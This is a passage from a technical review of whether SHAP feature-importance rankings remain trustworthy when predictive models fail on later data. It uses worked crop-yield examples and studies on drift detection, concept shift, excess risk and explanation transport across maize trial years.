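| Loss-based SHAP value, 2021–2023 | −2.00 | −0.21 |
| Loss-based SHAP value, 2024 | +0.80 | −0.83 |

Ordinary SHAP importance ranks rain first in both periods. The loss-based values show that rain greatly reduced the error in the training years and increased it in 2024. A developer would therefore know to check whether rain's effect on the harvest had changed.

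Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year, ran it on the next three as if it were in use, and plotted each feature's loss-based SHAP values over time.

Researchers deliberately introduced one fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The swap did not noticeably change the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. The SHAP values for room 6, however, changed from negative to positive when the swap began.

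The plots also led them to two problems they had not known about. Errors from the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply for a short time, and the hospital's records showed that a broken software link had left the field blank for some patients. The other problem developed slowly. A feature marking procedures for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first but increased it by the end. The hospital had started using new catheters and specialised staff, which made these procedures shorter than they had been in the model's training data.

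After noticing a trend in a plot, Lundberg and colleagues compared early and late procedures for atrial fibrillation and got a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 2,185 features, some trends will appear by chance, but multiplying the p-value by 2,185 to allow for this still gives about 10⁻¹⁵. The plots showed which features to investigate and roughly when the trouble began, and the hospital provided the explanations.

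The hospital model was not failing overall, so the study shows that the method can find local faults but does not show that it can explain an overall failure. The calculation is the same in both cases, but yearly data are much scarcer. A crop model gets one new season a year, whereas the hospital recorded tens of thousands of procedures.

### Warnings before the outcomes arrive

Loss-based SHAP needs observed outcomes, which a forecaster gets only after the harvest. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a warning signal that needs only the features. It has three steps:

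1. Compute SHAP values for held-out rows from the training period and for new rows whose outcomes are still unknown.
2. Train a classifier to tell from a row's SHAP values which of the two groups it belongs to.
3. Measure the classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen new row a higher score than a randomly chosen old one.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the groups apart. A higher AUC means the features now contribute to the predictions differently, which Mougan and colleagues call explanation shift. If the classifier is linear, its coefficients show which features' contributions changed most.

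SHAP values can reveal changes that simpler checks miss. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on two uncorrelated features whose product determined the outcome, then raised the correlation between them to 0.2. Each feature's distribution stayed the same, so testing the features one at a time detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

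*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared the method with seven alternatives. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between simulated features. Another used US income data and gradually increased the share of people from a group missing from the training data. The table shows, for models made of decision trees, the correlation between each signal and the size of the change. A score near 1 means the signal tracked the change closely.

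| Signal | Simulated features | US income data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on the raw features | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Statistical test on the raw features | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The SHAP method is clearly better than checking the raw features only in the simulation, a setting that suits the method. On the income data, an ordinary statistical test did just as well, and comparing predictions worked as well or nearly as well in both experiments. The raw-feature classifier may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Mougan Navarro used logistic regression to classify the SHAP values, and if the raw-feature classifier was also a logistic regression, it could not have detected a change in correlation that left the averages the same.

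Mougan Navarro also trained a model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from each state. SHAP values changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from place of birth. In this case, the four-year gap mattered less than the change of location. These experiments show that the signal tracks changes in the features, not necessarily the model's errors.

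*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) tracked the SHAP values and performance of an XGBoost model trained on 40,309 emergency visits in Southampton, England, to predict which patients would need admission. For each week, the study calculated each feature's average share of a patient's total absolute SHAP values. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives an admitted patient a higher risk than a discharged one, fell from 0.856 before COVID-19 to 0.826 during it. In March 2020, the shares for breathing rate and mode of arrival had already risen, while the drop in weekly AUC was still too small to distinguish from chance.

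This suggests that SHAP values can give an early warning, but not a specific one. Breathing rate's share also rose in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, although the model was performing as well as before. Simple counts had also changed by March, as fewer patients walked in and staff recorded vital signs more often.

### Failures that leave SHAP values unchanged

Explanation shift cannot detect *concept shift*, in which the features keep the same distribution but their relationship to the outcome changes. SHAP values are calculated without the outcome, so their distribution stays the same.

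In an example from Mougan Navarro, the outcome changes from a + αX₁ + βX₂ to a + βX₁ + αX₂, so the two features swap coefficients. The old model's SHAP values don't change. Only a new model fitted to the later outcomes would have different ones. In the simplest case, α is 1, β is 0, there is no noise, and the features are independent with the same mean and variance. The old model still predicts X₁, but the outcome is now X₂, so its R² falls from 1 to −1 while the distribution of its SHAP values stays the same.

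The 2024 harvests show the same problem. North had 400 mm of rain and 12 hot days, as South did in 2022. South had 200 mm and 8 hot days, as it did in 2023. The model had therefore already produced exactly the same SHAP values in years when its predictions were close, so the values did not indicate that R² would be −3.

Duckworth and colleagues suggest using this blind spot. If performance falls while SHAP values stay the same, they argue, the relationship between features and outcome has probably changed. This comparison requires known outcomes, so it can help diagnose a failure but not predict one. They also acknowledge that their method can't formally detect concept shift.

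A forecaster who relies on SHAP values for early warning can therefore miss one of the main ways a model can fail in a new year. A new crop variety or a change in farming practice can alter how the same weather affects the crop, and an unchanged SHAP chart is no evidence that the effect has stayed the same.

### How much SHAP values say about the model itself

Even as a description of the model, SHAP has limits. When features are correlated, interventional SHAP can combine values that never occur together, such as the rainfall of the wettest July and the temperature of the hottest. No training data have shaped the model's prediction for such a month, but the calculation gives it the same weight as a prediction for a realistic one. The resulting SHAP value correctly averages the model's predictions, but it may partly describe behaviour that would never arise in use.

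Molnar and colleagues regard this as a problem for learning how a model behaves on realistic data, but not for learning how it responds outside that data. Both aims can matter for unseen years. A future July may well be hotter and wetter than any in the training data, so it is useful to know how the model would respond. But the filling-in step also creates combinations that no future July will have, and a SHAP chart doesn't separate these from the realistic ones.

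*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It reports a 2025 mathematical result that SHAP values are uninformative about a model's behaviour without assumptions about the kind of model. Intuitively, a SHAP value summarises many predictions in one number, so very different functions can produce the same number for a given row while behaving quite differently on similar rows.

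They also prove that SHAP values become informative if they are nearly constant across similar rows. Formally, for a row x₀ and a region U around it, this means that

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every feature j and every row x in U

The region must have a positive probability of containing data, and the tolerances εⱼ must be small enough. Since a row's SHAP values sum to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, the condition can hold only if every prediction in the region differs from the prediction for x₀ by at most the sum of the tolerances.

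Even then, a common way of reading SHAP charts can lead to wrong conclusions. In one example from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts heart disease. When they raised a patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell, even though the SHAP value for age rises with age among similar patients. A doctor looking at that chart would naturally conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features that interact with it, and a chart for age alone leaves those out.

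The doctor's reading is exactly right only for an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature. The harvest equation is additive, so an extra 100 mm of rain always raises both the SHAP value of rain and the prediction by 1.0. Models made of many deep trees usually contain interactions between features, so the reading may be wrong for them.

Günther and colleagues propose attaching an "explanation card" to each SHAP explanation. To make one, the provider changes a feature directly for many similar rows, records how the predictions respond and draws the range of responses around the SHAP chart. A reader can use the chart to judge how the prediction would change with that feature if the range is narrow, but not if it is wide. The check uses only the model and the features, so it works just as well for a model that predicts badly.

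These results concern explanations of individual predictions, so they don't show that a ranking averaged over thousands of rows is wrong about which features move the predictions most, which is all the noise experiment uses the ranking for. They do limit what a developer can infer about how a failing model would respond to a change in one feature. These limits are likely to matter most for models that fail because they overfitted, since these tend to respond erratically to small changes in the features. A simple model that fails because the world has changed, like the harvest equation in 2024, is much easier to describe with SHAP.

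## The case that the cause of the failure decides what the ranking is worth

Both positions so far treat all failing models alike, although some causes of failure damage a feature ranking far more than others. For example, a model may predict harvests poorly because they depend heavily on things nobody recorded, yet still rank the recorded features correctly.

*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) claims that a poorly performing model's feature ranking can be valid if the cause is too few features, but not if the cause is too few rows.

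### Removing rows and removing features

Lee and colleagues trained random forests on nine datasets and then, in separate runs, worsened the forests' performance by repeatedly halving the number of rows or by removing features, starting with the most important. At each step they retrained the forest on 100 random resamples and compared its ranking with the one from the full dataset. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, and stopped once it fell below 0.55.

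Three of the datasets were synthetic, each with 10,000 rows and 20 independent features. The coefficients were proportional to the integers from 1 to 20, so the correct order was known. Removing rows made the ranking less accurate, slowly while the AUC stayed above about 0.8 and quickly below that. Removing features hardly changed the order of those that remained, even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. In one dataset, a forest with only 10 features predicted worse than a forest trained on only 10 rows (an AUC of 0.62 against 0.68), but its importances separated neighbouring features much more clearly.

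The six medical datasets gave mixed results, but in all of them the ranking moved further from the original as performance fell, whichever way the researchers reduced the data.

| Dataset | Rows | Ranking changed less after removing | Difference significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1,569 | Rows | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | Rows | No |
| Survival after chest surgery | 470 | Rows | No |
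| Heart failure | 299 | Features | No |
| Heart abnormality | 267 | Features | Yes |
| Breast cancer | 198 | Features | No |

Only two differences were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Removing rows did less harm than removing features in the three largest datasets, and more harm in the three smallest. This could be because a large dataset can lose half its rows and still have enough, but with only six datasets the pattern may be a coincidence.

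Correlated features are another likely reason for the mixed results. If a researcher drops rainfall from a crop model, humidity may take over part of its role, which changes the correct ranking of the remaining features. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment after deleting the weaker feature of each highly correlated pair. In 16 of 20 comparisons, across five datasets and four measures of how much a ranking had changed, stricter deletion favoured removing features over removing rows.

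They also offer a probability argument. To learn that one feature matters more than another, a model needs training rows in which the difference between the two decides the outcome. With features that are either present or absent, it needs at least one such row with only the first present and one with only the second. If the training set contains d rows where the difference is decisive, the chance of having both kinds is

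1 − 2(3/4)ᵈ + (1/2)ᵈ

This is one in eight for two rows and 89% for ten. The formula does not include the number of recorded features, but the argument assumes that the model can account for everything else that affects the outcome. It can't account for missing features. Their effects act as noise, and with more noise a model needs more rows to find the same ranking.

These experiments differ in important ways from a SHAP analysis of a crop model. Lee and colleagues used Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits separate the classes in the training data, and they held out no years. None of their models did worse than guessing, whereas a model with a negative R² does worse than predicting the mean. They also removed the most important features first, so a ranking could count as correct if it put the remaining features in the right order. For crop yields, such a ranking would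 omit the features that matter most.

### Excess risk

The pattern in the synthetic data makes sense once we separate a model's error into noise and mismatch, as in the equation for squared error given earlier. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, call the mismatch excess risk. If R(f) is the expected loss of a model f, and f* is the best possible predictor from the same features, then

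excess risk of f = R(f) − R(f*)

Removing a feature also makes f* worse, so accuracy can fall without any rise in excess risk. Suppose the harvest in tonnes per hectare is 6 + w + 0.5s plus an effect of hail, where the weather score w and the soil score s are independent standard normal variables. The hail effect is independent of both, with mean zero and variance 5. The weather and soil terms have a combined variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so without hail data even the best model has an R² of only 1.25/6.25 = 0.2. Its excess risk is still zero, and it correctly ranks weather above soil.

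Suppose the researcher has only 15 harvests. In a linear regression, the standard error of each coefficient is about √(5/15) = 0.58, which is larger than the gap of 0.5 between the true coefficients. The fitted model could easily rank soil first. With 1,500 harvests, the standard error is about 0.06, and the model will almost certainly get the order right.

Paillard and colleagues prove a version of this for measures based on the loss. One of them is LOCO (leave one covariate out), which refits the model without feature j and records how much the expected loss rises. They show that

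estimated LOCO − true LOCO = E₋ⱼ − E + sampling error

where E is the excess risk of the full model, E₋ⱼ is that of the model refitted without feature j, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rows. A similar formula holds for SAGE, the loss-based relative of SHAP, with the differences averaged over all sets of features. For permutation importance the excess-risk terms cancel, because the same model makes both sets of predictions, and the remaining error depends linearly on how far the model is from f*. Paillard and colleagues do not analyse SHAP importance itself, so their theorems explain the general pattern but guarantee nothing about a SHAP chart.

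For LOCO and SAGE, the formulas imply that it is better to average the predictions of several models and measure importance once than to average the models' separate importances. In data on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, an ensemble of ten models predicted body mass index from blood proteins with an R² of 0.62, while its members averaged 0.54. The ensemble's LOCO ranking picked out two insulin-related proteins with a known link to fat mass. When the models' separate importances were averaged, the values for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero.

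Excess risk also limits how far the argument of Lee and colleagues applies. Missing features that behave in new years as they did before can explain a low positive R² in held-out years. But a clearly negative R² means the model has excess risk, from poor training, too little data or a change in the world.

The LOCO theorem doesn't cover a change in the world. It rests on these assumptions:

- The training and test rows are independent draws from one distribution.
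- As the number of rows grows, the model's loss converges to that of the best predictor.
- The loss of the best predictor has finite variance.

For SAGE, Paillard and colleagues also assume that the loss changes smoothly with the prediction and that every combination of feature values can occur. Permutation importance needs the second assumption too, and correlated weather variables may violate it.

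A distribution shift breaks the first assumption, and usually the second. If weather affects crops differently from now on, data from another thousand past harvests will only give a more precise estimate of the old effect. Ensembles don't help much either, because all their members were trained on the same past data.

### Three failures with the same SHAP chart

Leave out the hail, and suppose that a model has learned the old relationship perfectly:

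predicted yield = 6 + w + 0.5s

In a new year the scores w and s have the same distribution as before, but the harvest depends on them differently. In case A the harvest is 4 + w + 0.5s, perhaps because a new pest destroys two tonnes per hectare everywhere. In case B it is 6 − w + 0.5s, as might happen if a high weather score means heavy rain, which now floods the fields. In case C it is 6 + 0.5s, perhaps because farmers have installed irrigation and the weather no longer matters.

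The SHAP values come from the old model, so they are the same in every case. For a linear model with independent features, they are w for weather and 0.5s for soil. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the SHAP importances are 0.80 for weather and 0.40 for soil.

The prediction misses the harvest by 2 in case A, by 2w in case B and by w in case C. Since w² averages 1, the mean squared errors are 4, 4 and 1. The harvest has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in cases A and B, and 0.25 in case C. R² is therefore 1 − 4/1.25 = −2.2 in cases A and B, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3 in case C.

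The permutation importance of weather is the rise in mean squared error when the model uses w′, a value from another row, in place of w. The errors become 2 + w′ − w in case A, w′ + w in case B and w′ in case C, with mean squares of 6, 2 and 1. Subtracting the original mean squared errors gives importances of 2, −2 and 0. Shuffling soil adds 0.5(s′ − s) to the error in every case, which raises its mean square by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

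| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in the new year | 4 + w + 0.5s | 6 − w + 0.5s | 6 + 0.5s |
| R² | −2.2 | −2.2 | −3 |
| SHAP importance of weather | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP importance of soil | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance of weather | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Permutation importance of soil | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does weather still matter more than soil? | Yes | Yes | No |
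| Does a higher weather score still raise the harvest? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a higher soil score still raise the harvest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In case A, everything the SHAP chart suggests about weather and soil is still true, and subtracting 2 from each prediction would fix the model completely. In case B, the order is right because weather still affects the harvest twice as much as soil, but the SHAP values show the weather effect in the wrong direction. In case C, the ranking is wrong, and only the size and direction the chart shows for the soil effect are still correct. In all three cases, the chart still describes the old model correctly.

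The test score doesn't show which of these has happened. Cases A and B have the same R², although one leaves every claim intact and the other reverses a main effect. The harvest has no noise, so the mean squared error equals the excess risk. Case C therefore has the lowest excess risk of the three, yet it is the only case with a wrong ranking. LOCO's error depends on the difference between the excess risks of the full model and the model without weather. In case A, both are 4, so they cancel and LOCO gives the correct value of 1. In case C, the full model has an excess risk of 1 and the model without weather has none, so LOCO gives −1 when the true value is 0.

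Permutation importance distinguishes the cases but can be misread. If b is the model's coefficient for a feature and β is the true one, the feature's permutation importance here is 2bβ, whereas the best predictor would give 2β². The two values agree in case A, and also in case C, where both are zero for weather. In case B, weather scores −2, so a researcher who sorted features by this score would put weather last, even though it was still the better predictor that year.

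Real failures rarely fit a single case neatly. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) trains yield models on several African countries and tests them on another. Rwanda and Nigeria were the hardest to predict, and their average yields of 3,993 and 1,256 kilograms per hectare were the highest and lowest in the data. Part of that failure may resemble case A, where the predictions are wrong only in their level, but a difference in averages doesn't show that weather affects crops the same way in each country.

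### Attributing a drop in performance to particular shifts

A researcher who wants to know what a failing model's ranking is worth therefore has to find out why the model failed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in expected error into three parts. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at feature values x under each, and let S be a distribution over feature values that are common in both. Then

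E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part is large if the new data contain more of the cases that were already hard in training. The second compares losses at the same feature values, so it measures a change in how the outcome depends on the features. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. To estimate the three parts, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones and give more weight to the rows it can't clearly label as either. The method needs outcomes for the new rows and enough overlap between old and new feature values to compare losses.

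The remedy depends on which part of the drop in accuracy is largest. In one test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under predicted employment in the general population with 66% accuracy. The decomposition attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought* (2026) similarly treats poor forecasts of American corn yields as a mismatch between the weather in training and test years. Such a model's ranking might still hold for ordinary years like those it learned from.

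Another of Cai and colleagues' tests suggests that missing features can do harm. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the features and employment. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The relationship had changed only because education levels differed between the two states.

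The same can happen between years. Suppose the harvest is really 6 + uw + 0.5s, where u is unrecorded and equals 1 in every training year. If u falls to 0, the result is case C, and if it falls to −1, the result is case B. The ranking of the other features stays intact only while the missing feature behaves as it did in the training years.

The three-part decomposition cannot separate cases A, B and C. The features have the same distribution as before in all three, so it attributes the whole rise in error to a changed relationship. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, also identify which features are involved in the change. They keep the old model fixed and look for a correction that makes it fit the new outcomes using as few features as possible. Here the corrections would be −2, −2w and −w. Only the last two involve weather,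 and its coefficient distinguishes them. When they applied the method to COVID-19 records, they found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospital admission after the Omicron variant arrived. The method requires independent rows with known outcomes from the new period, and it works best if the change involves only a few features.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley's formula to divide a model's rise in error among changes in the data-generating process. They switch the parts of the process from their old state to their new one in every possible combination to work out each part's share. They trained a model on intensive-care patients from hospitals in the American Midwest, deliberately under-representing older patients, and tested it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to the age distribution, and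 collecting more data on older patients in the Midwest removed 36.6% of the performance gap.

However, this requires a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) and measurements of every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues show why the graph is needed by comparing two processes. In one, X causes Y and the average of X changes, while in the other, Y causes X and the average of Y changes. A linear model's error can rise by the same amount in both, so an analyst can't tell from the error alone what changed.

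*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also uses Shapley values, but to explain changes in a model's average prediction. That average is 6 before and after the change in all three cases, so the method would have nothing to explain.

Some evidence suggests that when models fail over time, the relationship between inputs and outcome has often changed. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models on hourly measurements of carbon and water exchange at research towers from 2015 to 2018 and tested them at the same sites from 2019 to 2022. The inputs changed less over time than they did between sites, but after adjusting for that change, the error for evapotranspiration (the water lost from plants and soil) still rose markedly. They class the temporal test as mostly a change in the relationship, and give unrecorded influences such as soil properties as one reason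 relationships shift in these data. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a score of −0.145 in a test across time, and giving the model information about the context did not change it. Performance was worst where the correlations between features and labels had changed most.

A higher error at the same feature values can also mean that the later data are noisier, which would leave the best ranking unchanged. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tests for this by dividing the old model's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. If both models do badly, the ratio stays near 1 and the data have probably become harder. If only the old model does badly, the ratio falls and the old model is out of date. The comparison needs enough later data to train a good second model, which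 a single new growing season may not provide.

### Why a few held-out years may not be enough

These methods generally work with many independent rows from each period, but weather often takes only a few distinct values in a held-out test. In the Punjab data, for instance, every row from the same year has the same national temperature. Suppose the only held-out year has w = 1 everywhere. The harvest is then 4 + 1 + 0.5s in case A and 6 − 1 + 0.5s in case B. Both equal 5 + 0.5s, so no number of rows from that year can show whether the pest has arrived or the weather effect has reversed. If the year has w = 2 instead, cases A and C are identical.

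A second year with different weather would distinguish cases A and B if nothing else changed. At w = −1, the harvest is 3 + 0.5s in case A and 7 + 0.5s in case B. But if the level can also change from year to year because of new prices, diseases or seed varieties, two years can fit both explanations. Researchers then have to assume something about how much the level varies, or have enough years of data to estimate it.

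Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty here. *Calibrated inference* (2022) separates the error from having a limited sample from the error that arises because the sampled distribution itself differs from the target, and treats both as random. Suppose the effect of weather varies between years with variance τ², and that n rows from one year estimate that year's effect with a sampling variance of σ²/n. The average over T years has a variance of

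τ²/T + σ²/(nT)

Adding more fields per year reduces only the second term. If τ² is large, a dataset with 10,000 fields in each of three years is still a sample of three years.

With so few years, a difference between them is easy to mistake for the cause of the failure. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026), a study of cattle posture, reports that a classifier can separate sensor readings from 2024 and 2025, and concludes that this shift contributed to the model's failure across the two years. That may be right, but almost any two years differ in some way, and the study had no pair of years across which the model succeeded to use as a comparison.

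Testing more explanations won't identify the cause of a failure if the data are too scarce to reject the wrong ones. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether a shift has made the model much worse for some subgroup. If so, they test individual features as explanations and keep every one they can't reject. They designed these tests for smaller datasets, and a person checks the remaining explanations. But with only two or three held-out years, many explanations could remain, including some that had nothing to do with the failure.

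In theory, learning causes from changing conditions also depends on how many conditions there are. In *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work that can recover a full linear system of d hidden factors from at least d environments, each intervening on a single factor. They prove that fewer environments can be enough if the aim is only to list which factors changed. That aim is more realistic for crop data if each year counts as one environment, but the result still assumes a linear system, and a list of changed factors doesn't show whether an effect weakened or reversed. Records from outside the model, such as flood reports or a crop disease survey, may settle that question sooner than further analysis of the same few years.

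## The case that explanations need their own test in later years

A model can forecast a new season well even when its SHAP ranking puts features near the top that a model trained on that season's data would rank low. Good predictions in later years therefore don't show that the ranking still holds, and some researchers argue that anyone who presents an explanation as a finding about the world must test both the explanation and the predictions in those years.

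Suppose the harvest in tonnes per hectare is 6 + t, where t is a standardised score for mean temperature. A second standardised score, m, for maximum temperature, has a correlation of 0.98 with t and no effect of its own. A model that predicts 6 + m has an error of m − t, and its mean squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. The harvest has a variance of 1, so R² is 0.96, and it stays there as long as the two temperatures remain this closely correlated. SHAP assigns all the importance to maximum temperature. A model fitted to a later year might use mean temperature instead, and SHAP would then assign no importance to maximum temperature.

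Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, propose a test for this problem. They build one explanation from past years and another, independently, from a later year, then measure the explanation's transport, which is how closely the two agree.

### Comparing an old explanation with a new one

For this purpose an explanation is a list of numbers, one per feature. The signs give the direction of the effects and the sizes give their strength. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi compare two lists a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

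cosine = Σ aⱼbⱼ / ( √Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ² )

The cosine is 1 if the two lists differ only in overall scale, and −1 if every effect has also changed sign. Two lists of 16 numbers drawn independently at random around zero have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The measure can be tried on the earlier model, which predicts 6 + w + 0.5s from a weather score w and a soil score s. The model failed in a new year because of a pest (case A), a reversed weather effect (case B) or irrigation (case C). If the model's coefficients are the explanation, the old list is (1, 0.5).

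| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the old model in the new year | −2.2 | −2.2 | −3 |
| Explanation built from the new year | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Cosine with the old explanation | 1 | −0.6 | 0.45 |

In case A, the explanation recurs perfectly even though the model fails. Cases A and B have the same R², but their cosines differ. In the temperature example, the model succeeds, but the old and new lists could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Prediction and explanation can therefore fail separately. The comparison needs outcomes from the later year, so an explanation can be checked this way only after the harvest.

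### Maize trials from 2014 to 2024

The data come from Genomes to Fields, a programme that grows many maize hybrids at sites across North America. The records up to 2023 contain 107,399 observations from about 270 environments, each a single site in a single year. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi describe every environment with 16 concepts that an agronomist would recognise, covering heat, water supply, air dryness, soil moisture and the state of the crop canopy.

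They use these concepts to explain two things. One is the average yield in an environment. The other is how much yield there depends on a hybrid's genes. To measure this, they condense 2,425 genetic markers into a single score, the axis along which the hybrids differ most, and fit a line within each environment:

yield of a hybrid = α + β × its genetic score + error

The slope β is the genetic response. Where it is large, hybrids with high scores yield much more than those with low scores, so an explanation of β describes which growing conditions suit which hybrids.

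Each explanation combines two models. A linear regression on the standardised concepts gives the direction of each concept's effect. An XGBoost model of the same target gives each concept a non-negative weight, derived from SHAP values, which is larger for concepts the model uses more. Because the result is not an average of SHAP values, the study does not test the plain SHAP rankings that most papers report.

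The first of five forward tests compares an explanation built from 2014–2018 with one built from 2019, and the last compares 2018–2022 with 2023. Before the final test on 2024, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi fixed the concepts and measures and predicted a cosine of 0.831 for average yield, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942. They made no prediction for the genetic response because its earlier results varied too much.

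For average yield, the median cosine over the five tests was 0.83, and the lowest was 0.74. The 2024 value of 0.811 fell inside the interval. For the genetic response, the median was 0.30 and the 2024 value was 0.271.

Poor measurement of the genetic response could have caused the low agreement. To check, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi measured reliability by splitting the hybrids in each environment into random halves, estimating β in each half and correlating the two sets of estimates. In 2019 reliability was only 0.35, yet the explanation recurred well, with a cosine of 0.822. In 2020 reliability rose to 0.80, but the cosine fell to 0.006.

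They also resampled the data within a period and rebuilt the explanation of the genetic response each time.

| Later year | Cosine between resamples of the same period | Cosine between past years and the later year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

An explanation that looked highly reproducible within its own period could thus have almost nothing in common with the next year's.

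After fixing the main design, the researchers added three checks that help to interpret the gap. The first changed how they divided the data. Assigning environments to the two groups at random, ignoring the year, inflated the median cosine for the genetic response by 0.22, from 0.295 to 0.512. Holding out one year but keeping later years in the reference data inflated it by 0.15. Average yield showed no inflation.

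Another check replaced yield with grain moisture. The median cosine was 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the genetic response, so explanations that depend on genotype can recur. The final check replaced the combined method with the coefficients of a ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Both cosines for yield were lower, at 0.59 for the average and 0.23 for the genetic response, but the genetic response still recurred less well than the average.

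### What the maize trials leave open

The trials show that an explanation can be reproducible within one period and still not recur in a later one. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi report no forecast accuracy, so the trials don't establish whether this happens with models that predict well.

The high cosines for average yield are also weak evidence about rankings. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi ranked the 16 concepts by absolute importance, the 2024 ranking had a correlation of only 0.388 with the ranking from earlier years, and the two shared three of their top five concepts. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. For the genetic response, the correlation was −0.697 and the rankings shared none of their top five concepts.

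The cosine can be high even when the rankings match poorly, because matching signs raise it. If all 16 signs agree and the sizes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the cosine averages about 0.75 even though the rankings are unrelated. In 2024, 14 of the 16 signs for average yield matched the forecast. One exception was water during grain filling, which was forecast to be negative but had an entry of +0.892. That is close in size to the −0.989 for heat at flowering, which had the forecast sign.

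Two studies of plain SHAP values found similar mismatches. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), SHAP importances from different years had cosine similarities of at least 0.991 but rank correlations between 0.758 and 0.912. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns of an "illusion of stability" when researchers report only distances between SHAP values, because small differences in those values can change which features rank highest.

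The cause of the low transport for the genetic response is unknown. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi list changed growing conditions, refitting and estimation error as possible causes but do not choose between them. Estimation error is a serious possibility because the 2024 explanation required estimating the effects of 16 correlated concepts from 22 environments. The later explanation also reflects only differences between sites in one year, whereas the reference explanation includes differences between years. High agreement between resamples can't rule out these causes, because resamples of one period share the same weather. The moisture result shows that the method can find recurring explanations in the same trials, but the genetic response of moisture was also easier to measure, with a reliability of 0.84.

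### Equally accurate models with different rankings

The claim that accuracy is not enough has stronger support from studies of the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after Akira Kurosawa's film about four conflicting accounts of a crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

{ f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

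where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss and f* is the best model in F. A researcher who publishes a SHAP chart has usually picked one member of this set. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), programs can now list or represent the whole set for some classes, including decision trees.

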